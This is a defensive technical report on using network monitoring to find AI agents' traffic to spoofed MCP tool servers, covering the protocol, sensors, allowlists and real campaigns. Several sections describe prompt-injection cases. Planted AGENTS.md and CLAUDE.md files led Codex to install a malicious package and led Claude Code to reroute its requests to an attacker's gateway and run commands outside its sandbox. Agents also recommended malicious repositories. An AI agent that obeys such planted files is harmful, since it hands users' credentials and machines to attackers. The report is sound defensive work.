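# Detecting AI agents' traffic to spoofed tool servers by network monitoring

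## How agents call tool servers and where a network can observe it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool might search a company's files, query its database or open a support ticket. Tool servers are programs that offer these tools, either on the agent's machine or across a network. Most agents reach them over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

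MCP does not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity. As Shen and colleagues point out, trust rests on the server's web address or, for a server on the same machine, its file path. So an attacker can run a server that impersonates a trusted one, and an agent that connects to it will send it credentials and data. An organisation can look for such connections by listing the servers, names, addresses and network paths it has approved for tool traffic and monitoring its network for tool calls that go anywhere else. How much it finds depends on which parts of a call are readable at each point along the route.

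### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes the host, the client and the server. The host is the application that runs the conversation with the language model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. For each server, the host creates a client, which is a connection manager inside the application that communicates only with that server. An agent with five tool servers thus has five clients, each with its own destination.

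The host keeps the full conversation history and decides which connections to permit. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into the other servers. This division protects the user, but it also keeps the reasons for a call inside the host, where someone who monitors only the traffic cannot see them.

Client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention for writing a function call as structured text. A request contains a method name, parameters and an identifier, which the reply repeats so that the client can match the two. A client uses the method `tools/list` to ask which tools a server offers and `tools/call` to run one of them. In the current version of the specification, dated July 28, 2026, only clients send requests, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). A server that needs more information has to ask for it inside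 a reply.

### Local and remote servers

A local server normally uses the stdio (standard input/output) transport. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches the server as a subprocess on its own machine, writes one JSON-RPC message per line to the server's input and reads the answers from its output. The operating system passes the text between the two processes, so no packet leaves the machine and no network sensor can observe the call.

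Remote servers use Streamable HTTP. The server runs as an independent process that can handle many clients at once, and it exposes a single web address, the MCP endpoint. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to send every message as its own HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser uses to submit a form. A developer can also run such a server on the same machine as the agent. It should then listen only on the machine's internal address, 127.0.0.1, and the traffic again stays off the network.

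Developers may also write other transports. The line-by-line format of stdio works unchanged over a plain TCP connection, so a remote call could cross the network without HTTP.

### One remote call from start to finish

Suppose an agent needs a customer's orders, and its host has a client for a tool server at tools.example.com. To get the server's IP address, the client's machine sends that name to a resolver, a server of the Domain Name System (DNS). If the query is in plain text, anyone on the network path can read the name. Encrypted protocols such as DNS over HTTPS hide the query from observers on the path, but the resolver can still read it. The machine may also cache the address for a while and make later calls without a new lookup.

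The machine then opens a TCP connection to that address, usually on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. An observer can now see both IP addresses, but the server's address alone may not show which domain the client is trying to reach, because many servers host several domains on one IP address (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*).

The client and server then perform a handshake in TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the handshake messages. The client first sends a ClientHello, which lists the protocol versions and ciphers it supports and carries its part of a key exchange. The ClientHello normally also contains the Server Name Indication (SNI), the name of the server the client is trying to reach, here tools.example.com.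 The server replies with a ServerHello containing its own part of the exchange, and both sides derive the same secret keys from the two parts.

TLS 1.3 encrypts everything after the ServerHello. This includes the server's certificate, a signed document that ties the server's name to a public key, and the signature that proves the server holds the matching private key. A sensor on the path therefore cannot read the certificate, as it could under TLS 1.2, which sent these messages unencrypted. When a client resumes an earlier session with a stored key, the server does not send a certificate.

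Only now does the client send the tool call itself. A request that follows the current specification could look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <access-token>
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_orders

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
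  "params": {
    "name": "find_orders",
    "arguments": { "customer": "A. Moreno", "year": 2026 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleAgent", "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines give the destination. Developers usually use the path `/mcp`, but a server may use any other. The `Authorization` line holds the credential that identifies the caller, and whoever runs the server receives it with the rest of the request. `Accept` lists the two reply formats that every client must support.

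The three lines that begin with "MCP" or "Mcp" repeat the protocol version, the method and the tool name from the body, so that equipment along the way can route or inspect a request without parsing the JSON. They also make tool calls easier to recognise. The body remains authoritative, and a server that processes it must reject a request whose headers don't match it. A server can also mark some of a tool's parameters for copying into headers, and a log of headers alone will then contain some of the data passed to the tool.

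In the body, `arguments` holds the data the agent sends to the tool. In this example it is a customer's name, but it could also be source code, a database query or an instruction to change something. The `_meta` block repeats the version and lists the client's capabilities and, if the client follows the recommendation to identify itself, the name of its software.

The server can return the result as a single JSON object, or it can hold the response open as a stream of Server-Sent Events, a format for sending text piece by piece, and report progress before sending the result. If the server needs more input, it returns a request for that input and the client resends the original call with the answers attached, so one tool call can produce two or more POSTs. A client may also open a stream on which the server announces changes, such as a new list of tools. This stream can stay open until either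 side closes it, with almost no traffic.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists features of older traffic that the July revision removed, including an opening exchange under the method `initialize` and a session identifier that linked later requests. Each request is now self-contained. Clients that support both older and newer versions may try the new form first and fall back to `initialize` if the server does not support it, so a network is likely to carry both kinds of traffic for some time.

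### Points of observation

An observer who can't decrypt the traffic can see names, addresses, sizes and times, but none of the example request, which is entirely encrypted. The table shows what is visible at the usual places where an organisation collects network data. A flow record is a log entry for one connection. An intrusion detection sensor examines copies of packets and raises an alert when they match a rule. A gateway is a device or service through which outgoing traffic passes, so it can block traffic as well as record it.

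| Observation point | What it records of a remote tool call | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | The name, the machine that asked for it, and the time | Whether a connection followed, and everything in it; lookups that go to another resolver |
| Flow records | Addresses, ports, times and volumes | The server's name; all content |
| Intrusion detection sensor | Addresses, ports, times, volumes, and the readable part of the TLS handshake, normally with the server name | The certificate under TLS 1.3; the HTTP request and the reply |
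| Gateway without TLS inspection | The same as the sensor, for traffic that passes through it | The same as the sensor; traffic that takes another route |
| Gateway with TLS inspection | The certificate, the HTTP headers, the JSON-RPC message and the reply | Traffic that takes another route or that the organisation has exempted from inspection |

A TLS inspection gateway splits the connection in two. It answers the client's handshake with its own certificate, which the client accepts because the organisation has configured its machines to trust the gateway. The gateway then opens a second TLS connection to the server and relays messages between the two connections, with access to their plain text. Because it acts as the client on the second connection, it also receives the server's certificate, which a passive sensor can no longer read.

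*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) compared what network sensors recorded with and without TLS inspection in a testbed. A Python program sent imitation agent traffic to a mock MCP server, first over ordinary TLS and then through mitmproxy, a program that performs TLS inspection. Over ordinary TLS, the sensors recorded handshakes, IP addresses, ports and flow statistics. They also computed a fingerprint, a hash of the ClientHello's settings that helps identify the client software. The fingerprint suggested a program rather than a browser and was not in a database of malicious fingerprints. With inspection, the sensors recorded method names and parameters, including terminal commands, SQL queries and local file paths. Because the traffic was synthetic, the experiment shows which fields sensors can read but not what real agents put in them.

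Flow records count connections, which are a poor proxy for tool calls. One of Sohail's profiles, which imitated malware under interactive control, sent about ten requests a second, or about 600 in a one-minute run, but the flow log for such a run held fewer than 12 connection records. The client probably kept its connections open and sent many requests over each, as HTTP clients commonly do. An agent could do the same, so a burst of tool calls might appear in the log as a single long entry.

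The server name is the most useful item that a passive sensor can take from the handshake, but clients can hide it with Encrypted Client Hello, which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026. The client encrypts its real ClientHello and wraps it in an outer one that names only the service provider in front of the server. An observer then learns only that the client is contacting one of what may be a great many servers behind that provider. Rescorla and colleagues mention that companies that depend on the name can switch the feature off on managed machines or intercept and decrypt the connections. If a company does neither, the log of its own DNS resolver may be its only remaining record of the name.

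### The client, the network and the server as places of control

The network is one of three places where an organisation can check a tool call. *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, a post by Gerstenhaber and Johnson on Cloudflare's blog, compares the three. Cloudflare sells a gateway with TLS inspection. PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* (2026) dates the post to August 14, 2026.

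A hook, a small program that the client runs at a fixed moment, can examine a call after the model has chosen a tool and before the client sends anything. It can read the destination, tool name and arguments without decryption, including in calls to local servers. The hook can then block a server missing from an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations), ask the user to confirm the call, or strip data from the arguments. However, a security team would have to reproduce the hook in every client its employees use, and one client's records never provide a full inventory.

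The server has the most context about the call itself. By the time it is ready to run the tool, it has authenticated the caller, parsed the message and checked the arguments against the tool's schema. Cloudflare checks calls to its internal servers at this point with its own system, WriteGuard, which gives each tool a risk tier. WriteGuard can let a read through unchanged, attach an audit record to a permitted write, or block a critical action before it runs. Employees cannot avoid the check by switching clients, but it protects only servers whose operators have installed it.

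A gateway sits between the client and the server. With TLS inspection, it can link a request from any client to a user and a device, and it can block the request before it reaches its destination. Gerstenhaber and Johnson write that the network gives the widest coverage of remote connections, while the client and server give more detail on each request. Cloudflare sells a gateway product, but they acknowledge that a proxy cannot observe local calls or traffic off the managed network, and that it must first distinguish MCP from other encrypted web traffic. Even with the full message in plain text, a gateway has no access to the conversation that led to the call or the code that will carry it out.

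An organisation can't rely on checks at a spoofed server, because the attacker runs it. A client hook could refuse the connection, but only if someone has installed it in that client. An employee can connect Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or any similar program to a new server with as little as one line of configuration, without asking whether the server is approved. A call from a client without a hook still has to cross the network to reach a remote server, and if it passes through the gateway, the organisation may be able to record or block it.

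## What makes a tool server spoofed

A spoofed server is a tool server that its operator passes off as another, trusted one. The false claim can be in a domain name, a package name, an entry in a public directory or the description that the server returns to clients. An honest server that an employee connected without asking is not spoofed, though either may appear as an unfamiliar destination in a gateway's log. The definition doesn't depend on where the server runs or what the operator does with the data. A server that relays every call to the genuine server and returns the correct answers is still spoofed, and its operator still reads the credentials.

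A shadow server is a tool server that people in an organisation use without its approval, whether the server is genuine or spoofed. Suppose a salesperson connects an agent to the public tool server of a software vendor whose product the company already uses. The vendor runs the server and there is no attack, but it is a shadow server until the company approves it. Most spoofed servers are also shadow servers, because the company approved the genuine server and not the imitation.

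The table sorts servers by whether they are what they claim to be and whether they are inside sanctioned infrastructure, which is everything the organisation has approved for tool traffic.

| | Inside sanctioned infrastructure | Outside sanctioned infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| True identity | The company's own order database server, at its approved name and address | A vendor's genuine public server that an employee has connected without approval |
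| False identity | A program that an intruder has started on an approved machine under the name of the payroll tool server | A server at an attacker's domain that the agent's configuration lists as PayPal's official server |

Some outside servers, such as the vendor's, are not spoofed, and some spoofed servers, such as the intruder's program, are not outside. An organisation can also let spoofed servers inside by making its allowlist too broad. If the list contains a cloud hosting service's whole domain, an attacker can rent a name under that domain and run a spoofed server there.

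A monitor that compares destinations with an allowlist reports everything in the right-hand column, including the vendor's server, and misses the intruder's program. Calling an alert spoofing requires evidence about who runs the server.

An investigator will sometimes find a server with no known owner and have nothing to compare its claimed identity with. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers an analysis of 542,207 open-source components by the security vendor Ox Security. The firm could find a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publisher, where nobody else could verify the code. The article does not make clear whether these percentages refer to all the servers or only to those the firm had flagged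 as suspicious, but some servers lack a known owner in either case.

Shen and colleagues draw the boundaries differently because their catalogue groups threats by remedy. Their entry MCP-01 combines identity spoofing with improper authentication and applies to clients as well as servers. Its category, which covers identity, trust and supply chain, also includes "rug pulls", where a server's behaviour changes after someone has audited it. Cryptographically signing a server's list of tools and having the client and server authenticate each other would help against several of these threats, so the grouping suits people building defences. In a connection log, however, a rug pull comes from an approved address, unlike most impersonations.

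Two other entries in the same category, MCP-02 and MCP-03, cover the theft and replay of access tokens. MCP has no built-in way to bind a token to a session, so the operator of a spoofed server may be able to use a captured token elsewhere.

### Compromised servers and bypassed gateways

A compromised server is an approved server that has come under an attacker's control or turned malicious. Its identity is genuine and its address is on the allowlist, so it belongs in the same cell of the table as the company's healthy servers. A developer can publish harmless versions of a server and add malicious code later, as happened with the email package postmark-mcp. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how automatic updates make this easier. A server's setup instructions can include a flag that makes the host fetch the latest package at every launch, so the version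 that runs may not be the version that someone reviewed.

Most malicious servers may be malicious from the start. Ox Security found that 82% were already malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare against. It might have missed earlier versions, but the figure suggests that checking a server once, before approval, would catch more malicious servers than watching for later changes.

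An employee can also reach an approved server by an unapproved path. Suppose a company requires all tool calls to pass through its gateway, but a developer enters the vendor's own address in the client. The server is genuine, but the gateway can't log the call or apply its rules. Checking server names against the allowlist would raise no alert. Flow records could reveal the bypass if the company collects them near its internet connection, because they would show the developer's laptop as the source where only the gateway should appear.

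### Look-alike names

Zhao and colleagues illustrate impersonation with a false PayPal server. An agent's configuration lists two servers, the genuine `paypal-mcp-server` and an attacker's `official-paypal-server`. The host presents both names to the language model. When a task requires a payment tool, the word "official" may lead the model to treat the attacker's server as the genuine one and send the call there.

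Someone must add the false server to the host's configuration before the attack can work. Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a server on a public platform under an appealing name, with a block of settings to copy. A user pastes the block into the host's configuration file. If the server is local, the host downloads and starts it at the next launch. If it is remote, the block only has to contain a web address. More than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available by August 2025, and Zhao and colleagues write that the directories Smithery, MCP.so and Glama had yet to establish robust auditing.

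The misleading name may never appear on the network. `official-paypal-server` is a label in a file on the user's machine, while the DNS query contains the attacker's domain. That domain could be any name, so searching DNS logs for misspellings of "paypal" might find nothing.

Attackers have used false names on a large scale. Island, a security company, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in a campaign it calls FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or AI Skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities). Public AI directories listed these repositories more than 600 times. One account name differed from a known developer's by a single character, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026).

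The same names can deceive agents that search for tools on a user's behalf. Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, and both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice. When Claude Code searched for a different tool, it recommended the legitimate repository in one run but also passed on the malicious one's installation steps. In other runs, it inspected the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it. These examples don't establish how often the deception works.

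The security company Straiker traced a more elaborate case, in which attackers impersonated a server that connects agents to health data from the Oura ring. They first set up fake accounts and copies of the project to make it look established. They then published a version containing malware and submitted it to directories such as MCP Market, where it appeared beside genuine servers. The malicious version's list of contributors omitted the original author, whom an ordinary copy would have credited.

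A package name alone can make a tool server spoofed. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes an npm package called `mcp-server-github`. Its publisher chose that name to catch people who wanted the official package, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. On every installation, a script sends out the machine's name and current directory in an HTTP POST. A sensor could record that connection before the agent has started the server, but the traffic would come from the installation script, not from a tool call.

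### Altered configuration

An attacker who can change an agent's configuration can spoof a trusted remote server by replacing its web address. The host will then send all communication for that server to the new address. The label shown to the user and the model can stay the same, so the attacker doesn't need a persuasive name.

The attacker may be able to make the change through a project the developer opens. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish article on research by the security company Check Point, describes two flaws of this kind. One let a project file, `.mcp.json`, start a malicious MCP server without warning the user. The other let an attacker route a developer's session through the attacker's own server and capture login credentials and keys. Both have been fixed, but many coding agents still trust configuration files that arrive with someone else's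 code.

MCP clients use OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password, and a remote server can also specify which authorization server the client should contact. A malicious server can give an attacker's address, and if the host doesn't check it, the login goes to the attacker. Shen and colleagues cite a worse case, CVE-2025-6514, in the client package mcp-remote. A malicious server could put a crafted login address in its reply and make the client run commands on the user's machine. An organisation that monitors tool servers therefore has to check the login destinations as well.

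Altered settings tend to persist. Zhao and colleagues note that most hosts start a registered local server at every launch without asking the user again. If that server contacts an attacker each time it starts, a single edit to the settings gives a sensor several chances to record the connection.

### Tampered DNS records

An attacker can also leave the configuration alone and change the answer to the DNS query. The agent's client asks for the address of tools.example.com and receives the address of the attacker's machine. The attacker might do this by taking over the account the company uses to manage its domain, or by interfering with the resolver. Someone who registers an abandoned domain can also receive its old traffic, without tampering with anything.

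The DNS log and the TLS handshake now contain the approved name, so a monitor that checks only names will treat the connection as normal. A monitor that checks addresses may detect the changed address. The client's certificate check will still normally fail unless the attacker has a valid certificate for the name.

Shen and colleagues call DNS tampering "DNS rebinding", but the term usually refers to a different attack, in which the attacker owns the domain and no one else's record changes. The attack takes place in several steps:

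1. The victim opens a page on the attacker's domain, and the browser looks up the domain and receives the address of the attacker's web server.
2. The attacker changes the domain's record to point to an internal address, such as 127.0.0.1, the victim's own machine.
3. A script on the page sends another request to the same domain. The browser looks the name up again and connects to the internal address.
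4. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the internal service as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read its replies.

If a tool server is listening at that internal address and doesn't check where requests come from, the script can call its tools. In this attack, an impostor calls a genuine server. In DNS logs, tampering shows up as a trusted name resolving to an unexpected address, often an external one, while rebinding shows up as an unfamiliar external name resolving to an internal address. In a rebinding attack on 127.0.0.1, the tool call never leaves the machine, so the resolver's log may hold the only network record of the call.

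### A false internal gateway in Forever Security's tests

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) reports that the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from a planted text file called `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder. Developers use files of that name to give coding agents instructions for a project, and an agent that starts in the folder reads the file and follows it.

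Nobody knew how the file had got into the Downloads folder. Forever's researchers point out that a web page can save a file there without a click or a request for permission, and can choose the file's name and contents. They reproduced this with their own page, which shows that the method works but not that the attacker used it.

According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, carried out the instructions in the attacker's file in more than 90% of the researchers' attempts. Most attempts replaced the real package with a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file also made Codex change computer-wide settings so that later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too.

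The false gateway came from a separate test, in which the researchers wrote a `CLAUDE.md` file for Anthropic's Claude Code. The file asked the agent to save a new address in its settings and described it as the company's internal gateway, but the address belonged to a server that the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about 50% of attempts, and its requests to Anthropic's language model then went to that server.

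Each request contained the user's login token. When the researchers replayed a captured token to Anthropic's service, it accepted them as the user. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, the server could also pose as the language model and send the agent instructions to run commands outside its sandbox, which restricts what a program can do. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could run code within the same session by having Claude Code start a helper agent that immediately connected through their server.

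Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. The success rates also depend on the wording of the files and the versions of the agents, so they are weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere.

The false gateway stood between the agent and its language model and offered no tools over MCP, so strictly speaking it was not a spoofed tool server. But the deception was the same, because a file presented a server outside sanctioned infrastructure as a trusted one inside it, and the agent therefore sent that server credentials and data.

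A network sensor could have recorded different things in the two attacks. When Codex installed the package, a passive sensor would have recorded a connection to npm, which developers' machines contact routinely. TLS inspection would also have revealed the package name, which the organisation could compare with a list of known malicious packages. A gateway might also have logged the download of the instruction file, unless the web page generated the file inside the browser.

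In the Claude Code test, a resolver or passive sensor could have recorded a new server name and repeated connections to it from the developer's machine. Some or all of that machine's usual connections to Anthropic would have stopped at the same time. The new server's address would have been useful evidence, because a gateway described as internal should not have an unfamiliar external address. If the organisation had inspected the content of the traffic, it could also have seen the login token and the text of the requests sent to that address.

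None of this would prove an attack, because companies also route model traffic through gateways for legitimate reasons. An investigator could settle much of the question by checking the machine itself. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports Forever's advice to look in the project's `.claude/settings.json` for `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which determines where Claude Code sends its requests, and for any proxy or other address the user did not set.

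### Fake MCP servers on GitHub

In November 2026 the application-security company Apiiro reported a campaign it named MIOU. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two malicious MCP servers from the campaign, which posed as tools for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Their stated purpose was to check a wallet's trading volume and its points towards token giveaways. To run one, a user had to find it on GitHub, copy it to a computer and configure an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline to start it.

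The attackers made the projects look popular and active. When Apiiro ran 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make, a MIOU repository came first in 18. Of the 1,319 accounts that starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 seemed to have been created in batches. A bot made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes.

Apiiro ran a server in an isolated Windows environment. The malicious code started with the server, before the agent had called any tool, so a prompt asking the user to approve a tool call would have come too late. The server first installed the other packages it needed. About 18 seconds after launch, it fetched an encrypted payload and loaded it into memory. On a later start, it did this after about 7 seconds. The payload included a program that steals data and another that replaces copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own.

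The 23 addresses built into the second program had received about $49,900, excluding transfers between the attackers' own wallets. The first payments arrived in February. The total is for payments received, not confirmed losses, and Apiiro did not publish the number of victims.

These servers count as spoofed for users who thought they were the exchange's own software, because those users were deceived about the servers' identity. Users who knew that the servers came from an unknown developer were deceived only about their purpose, which makes them malicious shadow servers in that case. The false Oura server is a clearer case of spoofing because its publishers copied a particular project and presented the copy as genuine.

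A search for MCP messages on the network would probably have missed the MIOU servers, because they ran locally, most likely over stdio. But the malware needed the network. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) lists the connections, and ordinary sensors could have recorded several of them:

- The server downloaded its encrypted payload of about 10 MB from one of two domains, through the network provider Cloudflare. A resolver could record the domain name, and flow records could show the size and time of the download.
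- In 29 of the campaign's 36 repositories, the code could fall back to Cloudflare addresses with certificate checks turned off. If the code had those addresses built in, a sensor could see a connection with no preceding DNS lookup, though a cached address or an encrypted lookup can produce the same pattern.
- The malware sent stolen data to a fixed IP address on port 6673, with another domain as a fallback. A flow record would show the address, the unusual port and the amount of data sent.

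An organisation that had the domains and the IP address on a list of known threats could have raised an alert on any of these connections. Without such a list, an analyst could still notice an agent starting a new program, the machine then downloading several megabytes from a domain it has never contacted, and data then leaving for a bare IP address. Network monitoring shows the download and the outgoing data, but the analyst needs a record from the machine to connect them with the agent. Apiiro also published detection rules for the machine itself. The clearest sign is a file named `msedgeview.dll` in a folder that Microsoft's Edge browser doesn't use for its real components.

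## Deciding which infrastructure is expected

Before an organisation can flag unexpected connections, it has to decide which tool servers it expects its agents to use. It can define them by network, domain name, region or the path that traffic takes to reach them. Checking only the region may flag a vendor's genuine server that has an approved name but an address in an unfamiliar country, and a spoofed copy with an unfamiliar name may pass a network check if it runs on the same cloud network as the original.

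| Boundary | Example of a rule | What it wrongly lets in | What it wrongly keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address range or network operator | Only the company's own addresses and Amazon's | Any server an attacker rents from Amazon | Genuine servers on other networks, including approved ones that have moved |
| Domain name | Only tools.example.com and other listed names | A listed name that has a new owner or a tampered DNS record | Genuine servers that nobody has listed yet, or that have changed their name |
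| Region | Only addresses in the United States | Spoofed servers in the United States, or abroad behind an American proxy | Genuine servers abroad |
| Required path | Only calls that leave through the gateway | A spoofed server that an administrator has registered at the gateway | Calls to genuine servers that the gateway cannot reach |

### Address range or network operator

An address rule can list single addresses, ranges or whole autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a set of addresses that one operator manages under a single number, and a monitor can look up the number for any address. Address rules work well for servers in a company's own data centre, where the company assigns every address. They work less well for public tool servers, because most of these run on large shared networks where anyone can rent space.

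*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 endpoints from two public registries. Cloudflare's network hosted 85.5% of the reachable servers. A company that approved one of the Cloudflare-hosted servers by its network would also have approved most of the other reachable servers.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports different results. The company, which scans the public internet, found 12,520 MCP services in April 2026. Amazon had the largest share, at 22.4%, and Cloudflare was not among the eight largest networks. The eight networks' shares add up to 41%, although Censys describes the total as roughly half.

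The two surveys probably disagree because they looked for servers in different ways. Censys scanned addresses, and 61.5% of the services it found answered at an IP address with no hostname. The registry sample contained only published endpoints. Employees are more likely to find a server through a registry or a vendor's documentation than at a bare IP address, so the registry sample, though small, may be closer to what a company's monitor records.

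A list of individual addresses can't always distinguish genuine servers from spoofed ones, because servers can share an address. In Censys's data, 21.4% of addresses hosted two or more MCP services, and one hosted 177. Censys thinks the busiest addresses belong to reverse proxies, which accept requests for many servers and pass each request to the right one. If an attacker and a genuine vendor use the same proxy provider, their servers may share an address.

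### Domain name

A name rule still works when a server moves to a new address, and it can distinguish servers that share an address. Because people configure agents with hostnames, an administrator can also compare a client's settings directly with the allowlist.

A tool server's hostname may belong to someone other than the tool's developer. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes marketplaces that help users run a server on their own machines from those that run it in the cloud for them. Smithery offers both, Glama offers hosting, and MCP.so is mainly an index. When a marketplace hosts the server, the user may connect to an address the marketplace assigns. The allowlist should then contain that full hostname, not the marketplace's whole domain. If the marketplace puts many servers under one hostname and separates them only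 by path, a monitor needs TLS inspection to tell them apart.

A name rule also has nothing to match when a client connects to a bare IP address. The organisation can treat all such connections as unlisted, but it then needs separate entries for internal servers it reaches by address.

### Region

A region rule uses a database that maps IP addresses to countries. Organisations may need such a rule to comply with restrictions on where their data may go, but a server's country is weak evidence of who runs it.

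Ox Security collected 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers from five registries and reduced them to 5,095 unique hostnames. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article by the company's research lead, reports that 15.6% of the hostnames, or about 795, resolved to infrastructure outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. A rule that allowed only US addresses would flag all of these hostnames, over 95% of which are outside China and Russia. Ox Security is concerned that agents may send data to jurisdictions the security team never approved, but it does not claim that the foreign servers are malicious.

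The share of servers outside the United States depends heavily on how researchers find them. Of the 7,697 services that Censys reached at bare addresses, 39.7% were in the United States, 12% in China and 9% in Germany. The same rule would exclude about 60% of these. Neither survey measured how much traffic each server receives, so a server that thousands of companies use counts the same as an abandoned one.

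A server may also be in a different country from its address. Ox Security found that 0.45% of hostnames, or about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, mainly ngrok-free. A program on a personal computer connects out to the tunnelling company, which provides a public name and forwards requests to the computer. The monitor records the tunnelling company's address, and the computer could be anywhere. Censys found a server called `mac-bridge` that seemed to run on someone's laptop behind an address from the VPN company Tailscale. It offered a full command shell and access to the clipboard. To keep its agents away from such servers, a company can block the tunnelling services by domain name, which is more precise than blocking countries.

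Ox Security points out that an operator could launch a server on an American address and later route the traffic elsewhere. If the American address stays in place as a proxy, a rule that checks the server's region will not detect the change.

### Required path

If an organisation requires agents to connect only to a gateway, which then connects to the approved tool servers, the monitor doesn't need a list of every genuine server. Any tool call it detects leaving the network directly from an employee's laptop breaks the rule, whatever its destination.

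In Cloudflare's version, employees connect to a portal, a single managed address with a catalogue of approved tools behind it. Gerstenhaber and Johnson recommend introducing it in stages. Administrators first compare the destinations in their gateway's logs with the servers they have approved. They then move the approved servers behind the portal and block direct connections. If the company runs its own tool server, it can also configure the server to accept requests only from the portal, so that direct calls fail even from devices outside the company's network.

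Technical limits can keep genuine servers out of the portal. When Gerstenhaber and Johnson wrote their post, the portal could not reach servers on private networks, though Cloudflare was working on this. Some providers also require custom headers, personal access tokens or advance approval of each client, and the portal did not support every such arrangement. Employees who need an unsupported server have a reason to bypass the portal, and a monitor will report them along with everyone else who bypasses it.

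A mistake at the gateway also affects more people than a mistake on one laptop. If an administrator registers a spoofed server in the catalogue, the gateway will forward calls from every employee who uses that server, and all that traffic will follow the required path. So a company still needs a list of the exact servers behind the gateway.

### Building an inventory

An inventory lists the tool servers an organisation has approved, who is responsible for each, and what each may receive. The allowlist is the part of the inventory that a gateway or monitor can apply automatically.

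The first task is to find the servers already in use. Gateway logs show the remote destinations of traffic the gateway inspects. Settings files on managed machines, such as Cursor's `mcp.json`, list remote servers by web address and local ones by the command that starts them. Teams may also know of servers that appear in neither source, such as one that runs only at the end of each quarter.

A company can search its own network for further servers with a method that researchers used on the public internet in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). The researchers searched Shodan and FOFA, two search engines for internet-connected systems, for signs of MCP such as the text `mcp-session-id`. They then sent each candidate an `initialize` request and kept only those that returned a valid MCP reply. Because the July 2026 specification removed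 `initialize`, a company's probe should also try the newer `server/discover` method.

Public registries are a poor substitute for this search. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that MCP servers have no register in DNS and use no predictable ports. The study combined eleven sources, including certificate logs, package libraries and internet scans, to confirm 640 production servers. Guo and colleagues crawled six marketplaces in the summer of 2025 and discarded 52.4% of 16,950 server entries as placeholders, inactive copies or projects without working code. Fewer than 7% of projects appeared in four or more marketplaces, so an organisation that consulted only one would miss many projects.

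Most registry entries don't include the network address that tool calls go to. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 52,539 servers from four registries that act as indexes, and 99.16% of the entries linked to GitHub repositories. A repository's address shows where to download the code, but an agent may run that code locally or connect to a copy on any host.

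If a company copies last month's destinations into its allowlist, it will approve any spoofed server that its agents were already calling. Someone has to confirm each entry with the supposed operator, using the operator's own documentation or an existing contact. A search result or an agent's recommendation is not enough.

For packages, the reviewer needs the publisher as well as the exact name. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in an added part such as `-mcp` or `mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many may be independent projects, but a reviewer who checks the name from memory could easily approve the wrong package.

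### Turning the inventory into an allowlist

An inventory record for the order server from the earlier example could look like this:

```yaml
server: Example Vendor orders
endpoint: https://tools.example.com/mcp
login_hosts: [login.example.com]
publisher: Example Vendor Ltd
internal_owner: sales systems team
permitted_data: customer names, order numbers
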